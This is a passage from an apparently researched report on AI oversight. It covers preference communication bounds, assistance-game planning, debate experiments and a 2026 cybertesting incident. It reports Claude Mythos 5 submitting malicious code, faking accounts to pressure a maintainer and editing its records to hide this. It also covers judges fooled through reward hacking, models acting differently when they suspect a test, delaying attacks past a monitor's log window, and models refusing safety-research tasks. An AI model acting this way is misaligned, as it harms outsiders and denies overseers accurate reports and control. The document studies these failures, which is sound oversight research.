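A separate lower bound concerns rare events, which sampling can miss, just as simulation can when the manager checks a plan. If two agents' priors differ only on states with total probability ν, an agent who learns about the other's beliefs by sampling needs on the order of 1/ν samples to notice. The proof shows only that sampling will miss some rare states. Nayebi infers from it that reward hacking, in which an AI earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. But an AI would still have to find those states and have a reason to exploit them, and an overseer who can read the code is not limited to sampling.

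### Preferences that take too long to state

In Nayebi's model everyone can evaluate the same objectives, but the agents have different beliefs about the world. An older result covers private preferences. Suppose the manager's staff and the AI must divide forty jobs between them. The AI knows how much value it would add by handling any set of jobs, and the manager knows the same for her staff. Both are honest and want the division with the highest total value.

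Jobs can interact. Handling refunds, for example, may be worth more to whoever also checks for fraud. When jobs interact, each side's knowledge is a table with an entry for every nonempty set of jobs, which is 2ᴸ − 1 entries for L jobs. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that finding the best division takes at least as much communication as sending one side's entire table.

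The proof pairs each table with a mirror image. If v(S) is the AI's value for the set S, the mirror image gives the staff a value of v(all jobs) − v(S) for the remaining jobs, so every division has the same total. Suppose two different tables, v and w, each paired with its own mirror image, lead to the same conversation. Since neither side sees the other's table, the conversation would also be the same if the AI had v and the staff had the mirror image of w, or if the AI had w and the staff had the mirror image of v. The set S that the AI receives would have to maximize v(S) − w(S) in the first case and w(S) − v(S) in the second. That is possible only if the difference is the same for every set. Both tables give zero to the empty set, so they would have to be identical. Each possible table therefore needs its own conversation.

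Accepting a worse division does little to reduce how much the two sides must communicate, unless they settle for half of the best total. They can always secure that half by giving every job to whichever side values the full set more. For forty jobs, Nisan and Segal calculate that guaranteeing more than half takes about 16 gigabytes of communication in the worst case, which would take 164 years of continuous typing. An AI could send that much in minutes, but the manager could not read it. Software could read it for her only if she had first given the software her own table.

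Checking that a proposed division of the jobs is the best is no easier than finding the best one. Even an adviser who knew both tables would have to announce a price for every set of jobs to prove it. The proof systems avoided this problem because the manager could evaluate the formula herself at the end, but here no single party holds all the data the claim is about.

The cost falls sharply if both sides know in advance that the preferences have a simple structure.

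| Known structure | Finding the best division of L jobs between two sides | Settling for a good one |
|---|---|---|
| None, except that extra jobs never reduce value | At least 2ᴸ − 1 numbers | Exponential for any guarantee above half |
| Diminishing returns: a job adds less to a larger set | Exponential | 2L numbers guarantee half |
| Substitutes: a higher price for one job never reduces demand for another | Polynomial | Polynomial |
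| Only the number of jobs matters | At least L numbers | On the order of log L bits for any fixed error |

In the simplest case of substitutes, the value of a set of jobs is the sum of their individual values, so each side has to report only forty numbers instead of a trillion. With diminishing returns, the two sides can go through the jobs in order and give each one to whichever side reports the larger added value.

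Short messages don't guarantee easy computation. If many bidders each want only one particular set of items, they can state their bids briefly, but choosing which bidders to satisfy is NP-complete. Nisan and Segal still considered communication the worse bottleneck in practice. Computers of the time could find the best allocation of hundreds of items once they had the bids, while simulations of the bidding could handle no more than about a dozen items.

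### Does oversight need this much agreement?

Nayebi recommends that developers choose a small set of objectives and concentrate on the states where mistakes are dangerous. Nisan and Segal's results suggest also looking for objectives with a simple structure. A manager with ten concerns has to convey only ten numbers if she can score each concern separately and add up the scores, but 1,023 if every combination of concerns needs its own score.

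However, an overseer rarely needs to agree with an AI about everything. Suppose she approves any release with less than a 10 percent chance of failure. If the AI's estimate is 1 percent and hers is 5, both estimates lead to the same decision. Nayebi accepts that the two sides don't always need to agree on full expectations, and notes that the framework also covers agreement on the best action. The worst-case bounds still apply to that version, but many real decisions depend on a single fact, such as whether the shelf bracket in Tong's warehouse was damaged.

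The manager can also wait for cases to arise. If the payment system passes through 10,000 combinations of settings in a year, she has at most 10,000 questions to answer, however many preferences she could state. Fern and Tadepalli's assistant learns in this way. It is guaranteed to have at most log₂|G| offers rejected, where G is the set of possible goals. This guarantee is useless for arbitrary preferences, since a separate yes or no for each of 2⁴⁰ combinations allows 2^(2⁴⁰) possible goals and hence about a trillion rejections. But the assistant cannot have more offers rejected than it makes. Waiting is a poor policy only where the first mistake would be irreversible, so the manager should discuss those cases beforehand.

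*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* proposes a narrower target than agreement on values. A corrigible AI, as Nayebi describes it in a June 2026 talk, accepts human intervention, does not resist or manipulate correction, and otherwise does its task. Ranking a few such requirements above the task reward keeps M small but does not reduce the number of states in which the AI must apply them. The manager and the AI could agree that it should never manipulate her and still disagree about whether leaving a minor alarm out of a summary counts as manipulation.

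## Experiments with planning algorithms

Researchers have timed planning algorithms on many small tasks. The running times grow quickly where the theorems imply they should, but most of the tasks are far easier than the worst case.

### Private preferences in a small kitchen

The simulated kitchen of Malik and colleagues is an early example. Their planner computes the human's best action separately for each recipe she might want, instead of searching complete decision rules. With two ingredients, the human and the robot each have three actions, since each can prepare either ingredient or wait. The table gives the time needed to find the robot's optimal policy.

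| Possible recipes | Searching decision rules | Separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory (16 GB) | 0.31 seconds |

Their theorem predicts a saving of order 3^|Θ| in each step of value iteration, which is 9 for two recipes and 27 for three. The measured savings were about 60 and 3,500. They are larger than predicted, probably because the surplus plans from one step multiply the work in the next.

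Extra ingredients slowed both methods much more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, the old method failed to finish within two hours, while the new one took five seconds. This also fits the theory, because the number of possible robot plans still grows very quickly with the number of human actions.

### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

Six recipes are far fewer than the goals a real person might have. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the design for a house, but both the human and the assistant can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, with ten block types including air. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work.

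They first replaced the human with a fixed model of how people build. The assistant then faces a POMDP, as in Fern and Tadepalli's hidden-goal problem, so there is no need to compute a joint plan for the human and the assistant. Their preferred human model plans as if the assistant did nothing, so it never chooses an action to teach the assistant.

The resulting POMDP is still much too large to solve exactly. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero needs to know the reward and what follows each move, but here both depend on the hidden design. AssistanceZero's network therefore reads the history of the game and makes four predictions: which actions are promising for the assistant, how much reward is still to come, what the human will do next, and which block type belongs at each location. The search uses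 them as follows:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples a human action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward from the predicted block types.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new situation, where it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward.

After many such simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the human's actual actions and the true design.

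The prediction of the design consists of 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each location. So few numbers are enough to compute the expected reward because the reward is a sum over locations. If a location should hold stone with probability 0.7 and stay empty with probability 0.3, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, whatever the rest of the house looks like. If the value of each block depended on all the others, as in Nisan and Segal's hardest preference tables, these probabilities would not determine the expected reward.

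Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from rewards without planning ahead. They ran 1,000 episodes with a simulated human, using designs the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
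| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO after extensive tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO has to learn what the human wants and how to help at the same time, from a reward that also depends on the human's actions. Early in training, most of its blocks are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The tuned version did better partly because it received reward only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by doing the work itself and preventing the human from acting.

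Most of the computation takes place before the assistant interacts with a human. Training took about 8 million simulated steps, but the trained network did just as well without search as with it. A version that could not remember earlier actions gave no measurable help, which is expected because the human's actions are the only evidence about the design.

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a network trained to imitate an expert assistant, and with a human expert. They did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

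Nobody knows how close AssistanceZero comes to the best possible assistant, since computing the optimum is infeasible. The human expert's rating suggests that AssistanceZero could be improved.

### The assistant depends on its model of people

The experiment also required a good prediction of human behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight models. Two assumed that people build almost optimally, and their simulated humans completed about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 percent. A model that only imitated recorded players was too slow, at 9 percent. The best compromise combined imitation with search and completed 26 percent.

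Assistants trained with the two near-optimal models did worst when paired with other simulated humans. An overseer who uses this method therefore needs data on how people like her act, though perhaps not much, since the imitation data came from only 18 sessions with five people. But anyone can see what a person building a house is doing, and a manager's reasons for blocking a release may be harder to infer from her behaviour.

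### When both sides have private information

Exact solvers for general Dec-POMDPs have become much better at searching, but they still reach only short horizons. In *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs*, Koops, Jansen and colleagues present a solver that chooses an action for one history at a time, rather than a whole decision rule at once. Suppose each side has received one of two signals four times and must now choose between two actions. Each side has 16 possible histories, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, pairs of decision rules for this step alone. The solver instead makes 32 two-way choices in a row, and can abandon a partial plan as soon as an optimistic estimate of its value falls below that of another plan.

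In the worst case, the solver may still have to explore nearly every branch. Accepting a slightly worse plan can help much more. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024), each side acts only on its most recent observations, and the solver keeps a limited number of partial plans and looks carefully only a few steps ahead. With two signals per step, a full 100-step policy has about 10³⁰ decision points, compared with 783 for a policy that uses only the last three signals.

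The same work includes a second algorithm for checking the result. It computes the value of an easier problem in which both sides learn the true state at regular intervals. This value is an upper bound on the original problem's value. In a benchmark where two robots push boxes, the plans came within 1 percent of the upper bound for horizons of up to 100 steps. Koops and colleagues report that such horizons are more than ten times as long as exact solvers can handle.

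Guaranteeing a nearly optimal plan for every Dec-POMDP is still NEXP-hard. The method offers no such guarantee in advance, but for a particular problem it can finish with a proof that its plan is nearly optimal. On another problem, the gap between the plan's value and the upper bound might be wide, and the overseer would then not know whether the plan was poor or the bound was loose.

### Measured effects of sharing

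Peralez and colleagues tested how much a planner gains from using a chain of command in its computation. With two parties, a chain of command is the one-sided sharing in Xie and colleagues' work. The baseline planner solved each step as a mixed-integer program, a standard method for general Dec-POMDPs. Both planners worked on 30-step problems with the same sharing rule, so the difference in their times comes from using the chain of command in the computation. The times are for one planning update.

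| Task | Parties | Baseline | Using the chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 2 | 1,329 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| Recycling robots | 2 | 0.78 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 836 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| Recycling robots | 6 | More than 30 minutes | 1.9 seconds |
| Recycling robots | 8 | More than 30 minutes | 138 seconds |

The time still rises steeply with the size of the team, as the theorem allows. Going from six robots to eight multiplied it by about 70. But the theorem greatly overestimates the effect of a long horizon on these tasks. With two parties, two signals and two actions each, its bound for 30 steps contains a factor of 2¹²³, yet every two-party benchmark took less than a second per update. The planner is this fast partly because many histories lead to the same beliefs, so it can treat them as one, and partly because it plans only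 for a sample of the situations that could arise.

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) extends part of this approach to parties without a chain of command. It proves that a planner can always choose the parties' decision rules one at a time without losing reward, even if the parties will act simultaneously. But each rule must still work for observations that its party cannot see, so the problem remains NEXP-hard.

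More sharing does not always improve an algorithm's plan. In Liu and colleagues' grid game, full sharing lowered the two robots' reward over ten steps but raised it over four, compared with sharing after a one-step delay. The table gives their average total reward over 20 training runs, after subtracting any penalty for messages.

| Steps | No further sharing | Optional messages, cost 0.01 per item | Everything shared at once, no cost |
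|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Rewards in this game are never negative, so two robots with full sharing could follow their four-step plan, do anything for the next six steps and still earn at least 0.48. The learning algorithm failed to find even that plan. When sending messages reduced the reward by 0.1 per item, the robots learned not to send any. Liu and colleagues report rewards but no running times, so the experiment does not test their quasi-polynomial time bound.

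### More private knowledge, more reason to hide

An efficient planner may also find a plan that hides information from the overseer. Emmons and colleagues measured the incentive to do this in a game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the AI sees the second for some of them. The AI cannot send messages, but it can hide products before the human chooses.

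The experiments simulated 30,000 games for each setting. When the AI had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average reward. As the AI learned more of the second numbers, it did better by hiding more products, though hiding too many wasted what the human knew.

The pattern is easy to calculate for a human who always picks the visible product with the highest first number.

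| Products hidden | Average reward if the AI sees nothing | Average reward if the AI sees every second number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The average would rise to 1.48 if the AI could tell her the second numbers, so hiding products is a poor substitute for sending her a message.

The simulation also varied how reliably the human chose. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for her, even though it knew the second number for only two of them. A loyal AI that underestimates its overseer's judgement could take the decision away from her in the same way.

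Computational hardness would not prevent the AI from hiding products. Once it has decided how many to hide, its best policy is to hide those with the lowest second numbers, treating any second number it has not seen as 0.5. Emmons and colleagues note that deciding whether to interfere can be easy even in a complicated environment.

### What a good average can conceal

The problems constructed in hardness proofs have a single early signal that matters much later, require a different response to each history, and allow small errors to ruin the plan. The benchmarks mostly lack these features. The robots can get most of the information they need from recent observations, the same action works for many histories, and the value of a house is the sum of the values of its blocks. Ordinary work often has a similar structure, which is a good reason to expect planning with a loyal AI to be easier than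 the theorems suggest.

Average reward is a weaker basis for oversight. Suppose the best plan for the payment system earns 100 a day. Another plan earns 100 on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the other day it charges thousands of customers twice and loses 900. Its average is 99, so a solver that accepts any plan within 1 percent of the optimum could return it. The manager could penalize double charges much more heavily, or require the planner to keep their probability below a limit, but she can do this only for failures she has thought of.

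Shortcuts that work for planning may also fail for monitoring. If a monitor looks only at the last three days of logs, a disloyal AI can wait four days between preparing an attack and carrying it out. The box-pushing robots lost little by forgetting old observations because nothing in their world was trying to exploit the gaps in their memory.

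## Experiments and incidents with language models

The planners in those experiments maximized a reward that researchers had programmed, whereas a language model has whatever goals and habits its training produced. The tractable cases rely on various combinations of four assumptions: that the AI shares the overseer's reward, that it reports honestly, that the overseer knows its policy, and that the two start from a common prior. Recent work with language models bears on all four, though few of the researchers set out to test the theorems.

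### When the judge has not read the text

In the best-known debate experiments, the AI's advantage is that it knows facts the judge doesn't. Two language models read a long story, and each defends a different answer to a question about it. The judge sees the question, the answers and the debate, but not the story. The debaters can quote from the story, and software marks the quotations that match it exactly.

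*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

As in the earlier refund dispute, the judge in this design can rely on a source that neither debater can alter. The design doesn't assume honest reports, since one debater always defends the wrong answer. However, the judges could have answered many of the questions if they had been allowed to read the story. The results therefore don't show that debate helps a judge who has all the material but can't work out what follows from it.

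Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested that second situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues later found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even then, oversight may become harder as the gap grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap in playing strength, but the overseer's success rate fell in all four games as the other side grew stronger.

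### When the judge knows less about the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial with human judges and no hidden text. The trial covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and the judge picked one statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one statement, which might be false, and the judge could question the AI.

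| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is encouraging but modest, since those who read debates finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group. They also started well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so some of their gain may just be a return to chance. The results for AI judges vary too much between models to support a general rule.

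The same trial is also relevant to the assumption of a common prior. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. After reading debates, the first group's accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent, while the second group's fell from 13 to 8 percent. The same arguments moved judges with different starting beliefs further apart. Aumann's agreement theorem rules out such disagreement between ideal reasoners who share a prior and whose estimates are common knowledge. Among copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro given a false belief, however, accuracy rose from 4 to 20 percent. Instructing a model to hold a belief is a crude substitute for the model actually holding it, because the model may only be role-playing.

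Discussion among judges improved accuracy only in panels that mixed models. When people discussed a debate in small groups, 63 percent were right before the discussion and 62 percent after it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Copies in the minority tended to give way even when they were right. Panels of seven that mixed models improved from 58 to 64 percent. If the manager uses several copies of one model as judges, she should count their votes before they confer.

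Debate also depends on honest arguments being easier to make convincing than dishonest ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some support for this, since models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. But the questions were subjective and had no correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether true positions are easier to argue for.

### Training against a judge who can be fooled

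A judge that is usually right may become unreliable once an AI is trained to get its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, so its main disadvantage was lower ability. In the baseline, the AI earned reward whenever the judge accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the answer.

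In the baseline, the AI's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6 percent in the baseline, 74.7 percent with debate, and 77.3 percent when an answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The judge's longer reliability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

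The experiment was also a limited test of the assumption of a shared reward. Kenton and colleagues prompted the model to behave badly, but training still improved its accuracy, with a larger improvement when training used debate. A goal given in a prompt is probably easier to override than one an AI has acquired in training and learned to conceal.

The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting each criticism to 150 words solved the problem but made subtle errors harder to explain. The debate theorems assume that the judge rules correctly on the small question left at the end, and this judge's bias toward long criticisms violated that assumption. The failure was easy to measure because mathematics problems have an answer key. A shop that trained its AI on the manager's approvals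 would have no such key to show that the AI was learning to fool her.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents had not been instructed to deceive anyone. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs.

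In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When the code was challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

One incident is enough to refute the claim that a model with alignment training always reports honestly, but it can't show how often such models deceive people. UK AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although it misbehaved in other runs with sound instructions.

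### Correct answers and harmful actions

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up study of why this happened. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation. A central question was whether it believed this and attacked for that reason. If so, the failure might lie in its beliefs about the world rather than its goals.

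Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by editing the summary that software substitutes for an agent's history when the history grows too long. They took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the rules. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

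After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

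A model trained on many artificial tasks may expect another one, which could explain the original mistake. But new evidence should then have changed its actions as well as its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task shapes the conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. They had no details of the model's training, so their evidence for the cause is indirect.

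For an overseer, this mainly violates the known-policy assumption. The questions were about the facts and the rules, and the model often answered them correctly. It did not promise not to attack, so attacking doesn't prove that it lied about its plan. But a manager who heard it call an attack harmful would wrongly expect it not to attack. In the shop, an AI might correctly explain why nobody should disable the monitoring alarm and still disable it during a difficult release.

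The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated security tasks. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave for not doing so in the other cases.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
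| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the task were easier. The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because these models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra, however, might behave better on a real network than in the benchmark, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The benchmark covers only cybersecurity tasks, and its percentages are not estimates of how often these models misbehave in ordinary work.

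### Reading the reasoning

An overseer can also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This reasoning is one of the main sources for judging a system's monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

The models' reasoning gave only partial warning in these experiments. Depending on the model, it included a mention of harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack. These mentions were often followed by an argument that the target was simulated. Such arguments can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look justified.

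Written reasoning may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

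A developer can examine the network's internal activity instead, but it consists of numbers that mean little to a reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate them into text using two copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives a list of numbers recording the model's activity at one moment and writes a description in words.
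2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

The descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. But the training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand, so a description could help the second copy recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

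An earlier audit shows why internal evidence is useful even if it is imperfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to about 8 percent when researchers weakened the internal signal associated with recognizing a test. The original score was accurate for the tests but a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. The 8 percent figure isn't a precise estimate of that behaviour either, because the intervention removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed other things.

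### Limits that nobody stated

The incident also accidentally tested whether the models would infer unstated preferences. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders or to use the internet only for downloading tools. It had assumed that models with alignment training would not need such instructions. Most runs stayed within the intended limits, but this doesn't show that the models had inferred them. When Mythos 5 stopped short of the attack in the later simulations, the main reason it gave was that the attack was impractical.

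Stating the preference directly worked much better than supplying facts from which to infer it. With the 16 factual additions alone, Mythos 5 attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model had usually been able to say what the rules implied, so in assistance-game terms it had less trouble learning θ than acting on it. A rule that fails in 12 percent of runs is still inadequate for preventing serious harm, though an instruction from the user might carry more weight than one in a summary.

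An AI departs from the overseer's wishes more openly when it refuses a task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. The lack of confirmed sabotage is consistent with a shared reward, while the refusals suggest that the models' preferences did not fully match those of their users. An overseer can respond to a refusal by explaining the task or assigning it to someone else, but she won't know to do either if the AI accepts the task and quietly does it badly.

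None of these experiments measures whether a model asks questions at the right time. Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building assistant was trained specifically for its task and could not ask questions. A direct test would pair a language model with a user whose preferences it cannot see, penalize it for each question, and vary the harm from a wrong guess. Comparing the model's questions with Tong's threshold for when the warehouse robot should request review would show whether the model follows a similar threshold, asks about everything, or goes ahead when it should have checked.
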